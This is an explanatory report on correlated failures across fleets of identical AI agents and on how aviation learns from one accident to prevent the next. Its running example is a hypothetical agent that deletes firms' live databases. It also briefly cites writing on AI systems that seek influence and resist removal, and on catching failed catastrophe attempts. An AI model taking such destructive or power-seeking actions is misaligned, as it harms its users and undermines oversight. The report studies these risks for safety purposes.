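# Loss of the chance to learn between failures when AI harms arrive at once

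## What does the argument say, and what does it compare?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many customers run the same agent, so one defect can do harm in many places, and the amount of harm depends partly on timing. Suppose an agent that manages company databases has a defect that, in certain conditions, makes it mistake a live database for a leftover test copy and delete it. One hundred firms use the agent, and all of them will eventually meet those conditions. They could meet them over the course of a year, one firm every three or four days, or all on the same afternoon.

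Suppose also that the developer needs two weeks from the first report to get a repaired version to every customer. When the failures are spread over a year, about four firms lose their data before the repair arrives, and the other ninety-six never do. When they all happen in one afternoon, the same repair comes too late for all one hundred. The defect, the developer and the firms are the same in both versions, but in the afternoon version there is no time to learn from the first deletion.

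The most extreme form of this argument appears in writing about human extinction. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that trial and error cannot work against such risks because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", since nobody remains to apply the lesson. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together and people get no chance to correct course afterwards. Christiano's systems seek influence, and after the disaster they remain, too capable to remove. The database agents are a much milder case. They are reckless, meaning that they take too little care over the consequences of their actions, but they do not seek power or wait for one another before acting. The firms survive, and the developer can protect its next customers, so only these hundred firms get no benefit from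 the lesson.

### The argument in steps

For reckless agents, the argument runs as follows. "Operator" stands for whoever maintains the agents and can change them.

1. The harms share a cause, a defect present in every copy of the agent.
2. An early harm reveals the defect.
3. The operator can find a fix and apply it to every copy.
4. The fix prevents harms that the defect would otherwise have caused later.
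5. When the harms arrive together, there is no interval in which the operator could do any of this.

The same defect therefore does more harm when its harms arrive together. But each step can fail, and spacing the harms out then helps less. For example, repairing one defect leaves ninety-nine others if each of the hundred deletions had a different one behind it, and a repair protects no one if customers ignore it.

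A year between failures is of little use for learning if nobody recognises the first one as a failure. A deleted database is hard to miss, but other failures are harder to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on groups of similar AI agents, points out that when such agents check one another's work, a shared error looks like agreement. Every agent confidently reaches the same wrong conclusion, so none raises an alarm.

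*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, an economics paper, relies on the same step. It examines whether society should delay AI until it understands the harms, and finds that the answer depends on how regulators learn. Learning from real use generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner and people can react to them. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it. But reacting takes time, so if fast adoption caused all the harms on one day, people would learn about them too late to prevent them.

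*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify deploying advanced AI, builds the later steps into a risk estimate. It uses "response policy" to mean what developers do after catching a failed attempt at catastrophe. Under the strictest policy it considers, developers withdraw all their AI systems after one clear attempt, until they have re-established the case for safety. The risk is then the chance that any competent attempt occurs, multiplied by the chance that one succeeds before the developers catch one. The paper is about systems that pursue a catastrophe on their own initiative, but the same structure applies to reckless systems if the estimate measures how much harm occurs before developers respond. The reckless case is worse in one way, because the first warning about the database agent comes when a firm loses its data, whereas the warning in *Safety Cases* is a failed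 attempt that may do no harm.

### Flaws, triggers and response time

A *flaw* is a defect in a design or model that every copy shares. A *trigger* is the condition that turns the flaw into a harmful failure. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) describes three monitoring agents from one model family that mistake a brief network timeout for broken hardware and unnecessarily switch a service to backup equipment. Their tendency to misread timeouts is the flaw, and the timeout is the trigger.

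A *fleet* is all the copies of one design or model in use at a given time. A *correlated failure* is the failure of several copies for the same reason, so that when one fails, the others are more likely to fail. Correlated failures can happen at different times. If an agent deletes one firm's database in March and the same flaw leads another copy to delete a second firm's database in September, the two failures are correlated even though they are six months apart. A shared flaw is enough to make failures correlated, but they coincide only if the copies also encounter the trigger at about the same time.

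A simulation in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) separates the effect of sharing a fault from the effect of activating it. It models a group of agents that vote on whether to let an action through. While a fault shared by all the agents is inactive, the group fails less than 1% of the time. When the simulation activates the fault in all of them, the group fails between 82% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the kind of fault. The programmers wrote this dependence into the simulation, so the results are not evidence about real models, but they show how much the failure rate can depend on whether a shared fault is activated.

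*Response time* runs from the first recognised harm to a working fix across the fleet. It includes the time needed to see that a complaint is not a one-off, find the cause, write and test a repair, and get the repair to everyone. Switching off every copy counts as a fix if it stops the harm. *Simultaneous harms* are harms that all arrive within the response time. Failures spread over a week are therefore simultaneous for a developer who needs ten days to respond, but not for one who needs a day. Operators can deliberately create an interval between harms through a *staged release*, in which they give a new version to a small part of the fleet first and widen it only if nothing goes wrong.

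### Why copies of one model share flaws

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers set during training. Every copy has the same weights, so any misjudgement that training left in them is in every copy. Copies of one product usually also run under the same written instructions from the developer and get updates from the same place. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a paper on spreading AI computation over many machines, warns that copies in different locations can hide a single point of failure if they depend on one update channel or one store of models. It recommends testing for synchronised software defects separately from individual machine failures. A shared update channel can also deliver repairs as quickly as it spreads defects.

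Firms add their own instructions, permissions and sometimes further training to their copies of a model, so the number of copies that share a flaw depends on where the flaw is. A mistake in one firm's instructions stays with that firm, whereas a flaw in the weights affects the most copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that a fault in one can spread to every application that depends on it and harm several sectors at once.

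Models also choose their words partly at random, so two copies can handle the same task differently, and how often they fail together has to be measured. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured this on thousands of tasks that one agent began and handed to another. When both agents ran the same small model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. The model failed on about 38% of tasks overall. Two agents that failed independently at that rate would both fail on only about 23% of the tasks where at least one did.

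Some of that overlap could come from the handover, because the second agent inherits the first one's mistakes. But two copies that never saw each other's output still overlapped on 83% to 85%. Giving the second agent in the handover a different model lowered the overlap, though only to 79% in one condition. These results fairly directly support the claim that copies share flaws. However, the model tested is much weaker than the agents firms now rely on, and a strong model's rare failures might overlap more or less. Both agents also had the same task, and so the same trigger. In ordinary use, firms set different tasks, and the experiment cannot show how often their triggers would coincide.

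### Errors across different models

A larger and better-known body of evidence concerns models that are not copies of one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 language models. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Excluding the questions that both got right matters because two good models will agree on those whatever their flaws.

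In one set of 71 models, when both models in a pair erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, tested on questions with more answer options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

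People often cite the 60% figure in discussions of AI monoculture, but it bears only indirectly on copies of one model. If models from separate companies err alike this often, it would be odd if copies of a single model did not. However, the study did not test copies, and it measured wrong answers to quiz questions, not harms or their timing. It more directly suggests that a flaw in one company's model may also be present in another's. A firm that runs half its agents on a second company's model is therefore probably less protected than it thinks.

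Newer work supports the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98% of the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting companies or model families may overstate how different a group of models is.

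### The same flaw, or the same number of harms?

The claim that simultaneous harms are worse because they destroy the chance to learn can mean two things, and people slide between them.

In the *fixed-flaw comparison*, the flaw stays the same, but its triggers occur either all at once or at different times, and the number of harms may differ. This is the comparison between the two versions of the database story, where the flaw harmed one hundred firms when the triggers occurred at once and about four when they were spread out.

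The *fixed-total comparison* asks whether a given number of harms is worse when they happen all at once than when they are spread over time. Economists who study attitudes to disaster usually have this comparison in mind. *Catastrophe aversion* (Treich and Rheinberger, 2016) compares one major accident that causes many deaths with many small accidents that cause one death each, where the total is the same. A companion paper, *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), states the comparison formally. Each of *N* people faces a probability *p* of dying. Their fates can be independent, or they can be tied together so that all *N* die with probability *p* and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is *Np* either way. With a hundred people and a 1% risk each, one death is expected in both cases. Independent risks give a 63% chance of at least one death and almost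 no chance of a very large death toll, while tied risks give a 1% chance that all hundred die. Rheinberger and Treich call the second distribution more catastrophic because it has the same average and a wider spread.

This set-up leaves out learning. *p* is the same for everybody whatever has already happened, so one person's death never lowers the next person's risk. That simplification is sensible if the question is how to weigh a disaster of a given size, but it excludes the possibility of a fix that changes *p*.

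If one hundred of the firms lose their data in both versions, the losses in the spread-out version could have happened in two ways. One flaw may have caused them all because the operator never fixed it, so the time between losses did no good. Or a hundred different flaws may each have caused one loss, with the operator promptly repairing each flaw afterward. Those repairs may have saved other firms, but none of the hundred in the count. In either case, losing the chance to fix flaws between failures cannot be what makes the afternoon worse for these firms.

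The fixed-flaw comparison carries a risk of double counting. The lost chance to learn is the reason why ninety-six more firms lose their data. Someone who counts those ninety-six losses, and then adds the lost chance to learn as a further cost to the same firms, has counted one thing twice. Under a fixed total there are no extra losses to count, so the argument needs some benefit of learning that reaches beyond the hundred firms. (Simultaneous harms may be worse for quite different reasons, such as overwhelming the people who have to repair the damage.)

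### What a failure can teach

*Same-flaw learning* uses one failure to prevent later failures from the same flaw. For example, the developer finds out why the agent confused live and test databases and fixes the flaw. *Cross-flaw learning* uses a failure to prevent failures from other flaws. After the deletions, the developer might test all its agents for careless use of destructive commands, and firms might start keeping backups that no agent can reach. Those backups would help against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Aviation accident investigators pursue both kinds of learning.

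The earlier steps describe same-flaw learning, so they fit the fixed-flaw comparison well. Same-flaw learning needs an interval between one harm and the next from a single flaw, and simultaneous harms leave none. Cross-flaw learning needs only some time before the next flaw causes harm. A disaster that is over in an afternoon can still lead to better tests the following month, unless it is the kind Bostrom had in mind, which would leave no later chance to learn.

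How much people learn about other flaws from a failure depends on how they respond to it, as well as on how much time they have. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. It found that whether and how anyone responds depends heavily on who built the system, who was harmed and how badly. Some incidents that might have been expected to cause controversy caused none. A hundred small losses over a year could therefore each lead to a lesson, or each be closed as a support ticket without anyone learning from it.

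## How does aviation use one accident to prevent the next?

Under the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the country where an airliner crashes must investigate the crash. The detailed rules are in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel. ICAO adopted the first version of these rules in 1951.

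The only permitted purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Courts can decide separately who was to blame. The investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator, whose own decisions may have contributed to the crash. They also keep cockpit recordings and witness statements out of other proceedings, because people might otherwise stop speaking openly to them. A designated authority can make an exception if it decides that disclosure matters more.

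The rules also cover near misses. A "serious incident" is one in which an accident was highly probable but did not happen, and countries must investigate these for any aircraft above 2,250 kilograms, so investigators can sometimes find a flaw before it kills anyone.

### From the crash to the fix

The country where the crash happened begins by notifying the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. It must use the quickest means available and must not wait for complete information. Annex 13 sets no deadline in hours, but a phone call or an email is enough, so the notice can go out on the day of the crash. Each of those countries may send a representative, and the countries of design and manufacture may bring advisers from the manufacturer, so the people who can change every copy of the design can join the investigation from the start.

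Investigators then secure the wreckage and read the flight recorders. ICAO requires them to read the recorders without delay but sets no deadline, because the time needed to recover them depends on where the aircraft came down. Recovery usually takes days on land, but searchers needed almost two years to find the recorders from Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

Within thirty days of the accident, the investigating country sends ICAO a preliminary report of the early facts. It may mark this report confidential, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, although Annex 13 recommends publishing it within the same thirty days if the accident has drawn unusual public attention. The investigating country later sends a draft of the final report to the other countries involved, which have thirty days to comment, or sixty if they ask for more time. It should publish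 the final report within twelve months if possible, and otherwise must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), lists the four parts of a final report: the facts, the analysis, the conclusions about causes, and the safety recommendations.

Investigators must recommend urgent preventive action at any stage of the investigation, so nobody has to wait for the final report before acting. Recommendations are not binding, but a country that receives one has ninety days to reply with what it has done, what it is considering, or why it will do nothing.

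An *airworthiness directive* is a binding order from an aviation regulator to inspect, change or ground a particular type of aircraft or part. In the United States, an ordinary directive is first proposed and opened to public comment, which often takes months. Airlines then get a period to comply, measured in flights, flying hours or calendar time. Emergency directives take effect as soon as operators receive them. In November 2025 an MD-11 cargo aircraft crashed during takeoff in Louisville, Kentucky. Four days later, before investigators had published even a preliminary report, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), grounded all American MD-11s for inspection. Investigators later traced the structural failure to cracks in the parts that joined an engine's mounting to the wing, according to IATA's safety report for 2025.

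Aviation can therefore respond to an accident within days, even when the final report takes years. Grounding the aircraft prevents further harm while investigators look for the cause, and a repair can come later.

The last step is to check that the fix works. Countries that receive recommendations must monitor the progress of their response. This confirms that the work was done, but only further flying can show whether it solved the problem. Airlines keep inspecting the repaired part and reporting faults for as long as the aircraft type flies. If significant new evidence appears, the investigating country must reopen the case.

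### Late and missing reports

Many investigations never reach a published final report. Mark Searle, IATA's director of safety, writes in *The Safety Paradox* (2026) that countries completed only 63% of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 in line with Annex 13. IATA's safety report bases the same percentage on 203 accidents, which means about 75 had no completed investigation. The report adds that some regions come close to meeting the deadlines while others lag far behind.

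Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026), a Reuters story from a November conference, gives a more recent and lower figure from Searle, that only about half of investigated accidents get a published final report. The story does not give the period this figure covers, so the two figures do not establish a decline. At the time, China had still not published its final report on a 2022 China Eastern crash, and the report on the June 2025 Air India crash, which killed 260 people, was also outstanding.

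Searle's explanation is that many countries now have so few accidents that they seem to have lost the capacity to investigate them. There was one accident for roughly every 269,000 flights in 2005 and one for every 760,000 in 2025. In the story that Claims Journal republished, Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, told Reuters that investigating bodies usually blame a shortage of expert staff, and that some cases are sensitive because somebody may have brought the aircraft down deliberately. In March 2026 ICAO approved changes to Annex 13 on conflicts of interest and access to evidence, but they do not apply until November 2028.

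Other manufacturers and airlines need a published accident report to find out whether they have a similar problem. When the report is missing, the loss of that lesson probably matters more than the effect on the original flaw, which a directive may already have dealt with.

IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, about one a week, so even if a final report arrives on time, about fifty more will have happened by then. Aviation can tolerate this because most of those accidents have other causes. The interval that matters for learning is the time between accidents caused by the same flaw, which was 88 days for one early airliner.

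### The Comet losses of 1954

The British-built de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. On 10 January 1954, a Comet operated by the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC grounded its Comets. While the Royal Navy searched the seabed for wreckage, a committee decided that fire was the most likely cause and had engineers add protection around the engines and wings.

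Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March, before anyone knew why the first one had broken up. On 8 April, a Comet flown by South African Airways broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The British government then withdrew the type's certificate of airworthiness, which barred Comets from carrying passengers until investigators had an explanation.

Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough built a tank around the fuselage of a Comet that had been in service. They filled both with water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in the cabin, as happens when an aircraft climbs and descends. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have exploded when it burst, destroying the evidence. In June the cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including its actual flights. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated stress makes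 cracks grow until the metal gives way. The crack had started at the corner of an opening in the cabin wall.

Wreckage from Elba showed fatigue too. That aircraft had made only about 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Naples about 900. A public inquiry under Lord Cohen concluded that fatigue had destroyed the first aircraft and had probably destroyed the second, whose wreckage lay too deep to recover. De Havilland redesigned the fuselage with thicker skin and rounder openings, and the new version entered service in 1958. The lesson also reached other manufacturers. According to *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017), the Comet losses are why all airliners have oval windows.

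De Havilland had tested for fatigue before the Comet entered service, and its test section had survived some 16,000 cycles of pressure. But engineers had already pressurized that section far beyond what a cabin undergoes in flight, which slightly stretched the metal at the corners of the openings and made it more resistant to fatigue. The Comets in service had not been pressurized that far, so the test greatly overestimated how long they would last.

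Every early Comet had the flaw, but it caused a failure only after the stress of many flights had built up. Airlines had put the aircraft into service at different times and used them at different rates, so the cabins did not all wear out together. This gave BOAC time to ground its Comets after the first loss. The grounding prevented further breakups for ten weeks. The 21 people near Naples died because the airlines ended it before anyone had found the cause.

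### Why tests are not enough

The Comet illustrates a general problem with proving that something almost never fails. Regulators must approve an airliner before it carries passengers, so they must predict its reliability. The FAA requires each safety-critical system to run for an average of more than a billion hours between failures. John Downer, a sociologist who studies how engineers assess risk, argues that no test can demonstrate this. A single system would have to run without failing for over 114,000 years, and testing many at once would still take too long.

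Engineers try to close the gap by giving an aircraft duplicate parts, so that if one fails another can take over. Suppose each of two engines has a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in a hundred million. Tests then only need to show that each engine's chance of failing is 0.0001, which is feasible.

The multiplication is valid only if the engines fail independently. Downer points out that birds fly in flocks, so whatever hits one engine may well hit the other, and that an exploding engine can damage the rest of the aircraft. Even a one-in-a-million chance that one event disables both engines would make losing both about a hundred times as likely as the multiplication suggests.

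The tests are also uncertain, because a test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and nobody has a complete list of those ways. To test whether an engine can survive bird strikes, the FAA runs it at full power and fires dead birds into it from a cannon. The birds must be freshly killed because thawed ones have lost moisture. Engineers still disagree about which birds to use, how many, and at what speed. In most engineering they can tolerate such doubts, since they can build a bridge stronger than it needs to be, but they can tolerate almost none when they claim one failure in a billion hours.

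By this reasoning, airliners ought to be much less reliable than regulators predict, but they are not. Downer cites a 1998 estimate that someone who took a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash. He argues that the industry's reliability really depends on three things, each of which needs the others, rather than on tests and models.

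The first is *service experience*. Thousands of nearly identical aircraft fly almost constantly for decades, which exposes rare combinations of circumstances that no tester imagined. The industry then studies what went wrong and makes small corrections, which Downer calls *recursive practice*. He calls the industry's reluctance to change anything else *design stability*. The lessons are often very specific, such as how metal cracks around a certain pattern of rivets in damp, salty air, so a new design can make them irrelevant. Manufacturers put composite materials and electronic flight controls into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

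Regulators also benefit from this stability. In Downer's account, they check that a new airliner closely resembles earlier ones, then assume it will be about as reliable. An army similarly judges its rifles by how often they have failed before. A stable design and a long record are enough to predict reliability, but improving it also requires studying failures.

A flaw can stay hidden for a long time even in a familiar design such as the Boeing 737. On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243 was at 24,000 feet over Hawaii when an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage tore away. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes how salt water had crept between badly bonded metal sheets, corroded them and strained the rivets until cracks formed. Engineers knew that some early 737s could crack, but they reasonably believed that the cracks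 would grow slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them, and that any rupture would stay within one or two small panels. The accident showed that they were wrong on both points.

Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one caused by a well-founded engineering belief that happens to be false. He contrasts it with the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accident", in which several trivial faults combine by a freak coincidence, as at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A normal accident is unlikely to recur in the same form, so there is little to learn from it, but an epistemic accident probably will recur because the other aircraft built on the same belief are still flying. Time between failures is therefore most valuable for epistemic accidents, which include those caused by a flaw that every copy of a design shares.

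Downer's evidence is mainly historical, so it is hard to say how much of aviation's safety comes from studying failures and how much from better tests, pilot training or air traffic control. Statistical studies of airlines address learning from failures more directly. Downer also acknowledges research in which many aviation engineers described the move to composites as a radical innovation. If they are right, the industry can handle bigger changes than his account implies. He replies that engineers who call a material radical after decades of military use must be very conservative.

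### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Downer uses Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, to show what happens without a stable design. It needed a new wing shape, a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway, and alloys that could withstand the heat of high speed. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, while the Boeing 737, by Downer's figures, made about 232 million over the same period.

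Concorde had one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000, in 27 years and about 50,000 flights. That is a rate of twenty per million flights, which Downer puts at an order of magnitude worse than conventional airliners. A single crash is weak evidence for an exact rate, but if the true rate had been one per million, there would have been only about a 5% chance of any crash in 50,000 flights. Regulators withdrew Concorde's certificate after the crash and grounded the fleet for more than a year while engineers modified it. Learning from accidents did work for Concorde, but the aircraft flew so little that the first major lesson took 24 years to arrive.

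Nuclear reactors are harder to learn from than airliners. If all of the roughly 400 reactors in the world in 2011 had run for sixty years without an accident, their combined total of about 210 million hours would still be too few to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. Reactors also differ from one another far more than airliners do. There are several basic types, each with its own generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local risks such as earthquakes and floods. After the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly argued that those designs had little bearing on the safety of other plants. If so, operators of other plants could learn little from the accidents.

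Some lessons carry over. Downer expects designers to stop putting all of a plant's backup generators underground, as they did at Fukushima. But reactors yield few of the detailed corrections that have accumulated in aviation.

Downer cites an estimate of one serious meltdown in every 3,000 years of reactor operation, which for 400 reactors means one every seven or eight years. That leaves plenty of time to investigate and make changes between failures, but no other plant is similar enough to benefit from the result.

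### What the loop needs

For one failure to prevent the next, four conditions have to hold.

- The system as a whole must survive the failure. A crash can kill hundreds of people, but it leaves the investigators, the manufacturer and the rest of the fleet in place. The extinction risks that Bostrom wrote about do not meet this condition.
- Failures from the same flaw must come further apart than the response time. If every Comet cabin had reached its limit on the same day, grounding the fleet that evening would have saved nobody.
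- Somebody must have a record of what happened. Without recorders or wreckage, investigators can only guess at the cause, and the committee that blamed fire for the first Comet loss guessed wrong.
- The lesson must apply to the copies still in use or to the next design. A manufacturer that replaces a design completely also discards much of what its failures have taught.

These conditions make learning possible but do not guarantee it. The Boeing 737 MAX met all four, yet two of the planes crashed within five months because of the same flaw.

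## How many harms does time between failures prevent?

How much harm learning prevents depends on the number of harms that arrive before the fix. A small model, made for this report and not taken from the literature, can illustrate how that number changes with the spacing of the harms, the operator's speed and the quality of the fix.

### One flaw and one fix

Suppose that a flaw would cause *H* harms over a time *T*, at a steady average rate, if nobody ever fixed it. The operator recognises each harm as a sign of the flaw with probability *d*. The response time is *τ*, and the fix prevents a share *q* of the harms that would otherwise have followed.

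Some harms happen before anyone recognises the problem. An operator who recognises one harm in ten will, on average, have to wait for the tenth, so the count up to and including the first recognised harm is 1/*d*. More harms happen while the operator works on the fix. They come at a rate of *H*/*T*, so the response time lets in another (*H*/*T*)*τ*. The number of harms before the fix is therefore roughly

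*B* = 1/*d* + (*H*/*T*)*τ*,

with a ceiling of *H*. The fix then prevents *q*(*H* − *B*) of the rest, which leaves a total of

*H* − *q*(*H* − *B*).

For the hundred firms with the database agent, *H* is 100 and *τ* is two weeks. The table gives the total number of deletions in five cases.

| Time over which the harms would arrive | Chance of recognising each harm (*d*) | Share the fix prevents (*q*) | Total harms |
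|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | 1 | about 5 |
| One year | 0.1 | 1 | about 14 |
| One year | 1 | 0.5 | about 52 |
| Four weeks | 1 | 1 | about 51 |
| Two weeks or less | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The first row is slightly worse than the earlier story, in which four firms lost their data, because the deletions in that story came at exactly regular intervals and the fifth would have come just after the two weeks ended. The model instead averages over deletions that come at the same rate but at irregular intervals.

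Even if the developer recognises only one deletion in ten, the first recognised one comes about five weeks into the year, and the fix still saves 86 firms.

The share of harms that arrive before the fix is *τ*/*T*, not counting those that come before the problem is recognized. Halving the response time *τ* therefore prevents as many harms as doubling the time *T* over which they arrive. A developer who could respond in one day would limit the two-week version to about 8 deletions. Most of the benefit of spacing comes from the first increases in *T*. Stretching the deletions from two weeks to eight saves 74 firms, and stretching them further to a year saves only 21 more.

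Real triggers rarely come at a steady rate. Suppose that fifty of the firms meet the trigger together on one random day of the year, and the other fifty meet it at scattered times. The first scattered deletion comes after about a week on average, and the fix comes two weeks later, so the shared day has only about a 6% chance of falling before the fix. The average total is about 6 deletions, hardly more than when all hundred firms meet the trigger at scattered times, because the early deletions usually lead to a fix before the shared day. If the shared day falls before the fix, however, more than fifty firms lose their data.

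### Fixes that only partly work

If a fix prevents only half of the later harms, 52 deletions still happen even when the harms arrive over a whole year. Engineers who develop military equipment call *q* the *fix effectiveness factor*, the fraction by which a fix reduces the rate of one kind of failure. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for weapons programmes, warns that a fix rarely removes a kind of failure completely. Its historical averages of this factor for whole systems range from 0.55 to 0.85, with a mean of 0.70.

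With *q* at 0.70, the year-long version of the database story ends with about 33 deletions. The two ends of the range give about 48 and 19. The handbook notes that software fixes may work better than this. But its figures average over many fixes to each system, and a single fix can do much worse, as when the fire protection that engineers added to the Comet did nothing about metal fatigue.

Time between failures also allows further repairs. When another firm loses its database after the first repair, the developer learns that the repair was not good enough. Suppose each new repair is finished two weeks after the next deletion and halves the remaining failure rate. The developer has time for about six repairs in a year, and the year's total falls from 52 deletions to about 14.

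The same issue arises in *reliability growth*, the study of how a system becomes more reliable as its developers test it and fix what goes wrong. The handbook distinguishes two ways to schedule the fixes. In *test-fix-test*, testers stop at each failure until engineers have changed the design. Reliability rises in small steps, and testers can see whether each change worked as they continue. In *test-find-test*, engineers wait until the end of a test phase to make all the fixes together, so reliability stays flat during the phase and then jumps.

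Pure test-fix-test is usually impractical, so most programmes make some fixes during a phase and defer others. The more fixes engineers defer, the less effective the fixes are, because nobody has watched them in use and noticed which ones failed or introduced new flaws. In the model's terms, a long *τ* can also lower *q*. Rushing can lower *q* too, since engineers who start on a fix while the test is still running may not yet understand the problem. According to a US National Academies panel that reviewed these methods, failures near the end of a test phase leave too little time for diagnosis and redesign, so planners also allow for a lag before each round of fixes.

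Simultaneous harms put an operator on the test-find-test schedule, but the failures happen to customers instead of prototypes. Test-find-test can be a sensible way to look for many different flaws, because each failure may reveal a new one and engineers fix them all before the next phase. It works poorly when every copy shares one flaw, because the hundredth deletion reveals little that the first did not, and in deployment a firm loses its data each time.

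Imperfect fixes also limit what testing can achieve, however long it lasts. Suppose that engineers are willing to fix the flaws behind a share *s* of all failures, and that each fix removes a share *q* of the failures from its flaw. Once they have found and fixed every such flaw, the average time between failures is 1/(1 − *sq*) times its starting value. The handbook says a successful programme often needs an *s* of 0.95. With that value and a *q* of 0.70, the system goes about three times as long between failures.

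These figures are rough guides for planning. The National Academies panel objects that hours of testing are often a poor predictor of reliability, partly because the models leave out the test conditions. A system whose developers fixed its cold-weather failures may do worse in the next test if it is held in hot weather. The panel therefore does not support using the models to forecast reliability without thorough validation. The objection also applies to the database model, since its steady rate *H*/*T* holds only while firms keep using the agent in the same way.

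### The effect of fleet size

A flaw can cause more failures before the operator responds to the first, even when nothing makes its triggers occur together. Suppose that a flaw makes an agent fail once in every 10 million hours of running. This is a demanding standard. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives aviation's target as fewer than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems combined. Suppose also that each agent meets the trigger by chance, so that one agent's failure does not make another's more likely, and that the operator needs 14 days to respond.

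Ten thousand agents running continuously accumulate 3.36 million hours in those 14 days. They average one failure every six weeks, so they suffer about 0.3 further failures on average before the fix. A million agents accumulate 336 million hours and average one failure every ten hours, so they suffer about 34. An operator with about 30,000 agents should expect one more failure before the fix is ready.

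The 34 failures all fall within the response time, so they are simultaneous harms, although no common event triggered them. Part of the loss when many copies fail before a fix is therefore due to the number of copies, and would remain even if the triggers were independent. The operator of a million agents would have to respond in under three and a half hours to get back to 0.3 further failures. If agents fail a hundred times as often as this standard allows, ten thousand of them would produce the same 34 failures.

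However, a larger fleet also gains more from the fix. Without it, the flaw would cause about 9 failures in a year among ten thousand agents and about 876 among a million. Counting the first failure, about 15% of the small fleet's failures happen before the fix, compared with only 4% of the large fleet's. As the fleet grows, more people are harmed before the fix, but the number it protects grows even faster. This benefit disappears if a trigger reaches every copy in one afternoon, because all the failures then happen before the fix is ready.

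### Low-stakes settings

In 2021 Christiano described a general condition under which developers can tolerate an AI system's mistakes because they keep correcting it. The setting must be *low-stakes*, meaning that any small number of decisions matters little and the system's average behaviour matters only over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours at a time, and then the developers reset everything. They also keep training the agent while it is in use, and need a reliable way to update every copy. Buhl and colleagues argue that this could be a low-stakes setting because the agent would have to take many bad actions to do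 unacceptable harm.

The formal definition uses *regret*, a concept from *online learning*, the theory of how to improve at a series of decisions while making them. Regret is the difference between the loss from a learner's decisions and the loss from better ones. Christiano compares the actual system with an *aligned* one, which does what its developers intend. Let *ρ* be the largest loss that any single decision can cause, and let *k* be the delay before retraining, measured in decisions. *T* is now the total number of decisions instead of a length of time. The goal in a low-stakes setting is to keep regret within some constant multiple of *ρk*√*T*, written *O*(*ρk*√*T*).

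The system makes *k* decisions before its developers retrain it, and each does at most *ρ* damage, so the most damage it can do in that time is *ρk*. The setting is low-stakes if *ρk* is small compared with everything that could be lost. Because of the square root, regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If *ρ* is 1, *k* is 100 and the constant is 1, the bound is 100,000 after a million decisions, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions it is a million, or 0.01 per decision.

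In a fleet, *k* has to include the decisions of every copy. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends content to many users at once and has to choose something for new users before it finds out what earlier users clicked on. A million agents make a hundred times as many decisions in two weeks as ten thousand do, so the same product could be low-stakes in a small trial and high-stakes once everybody uses it.

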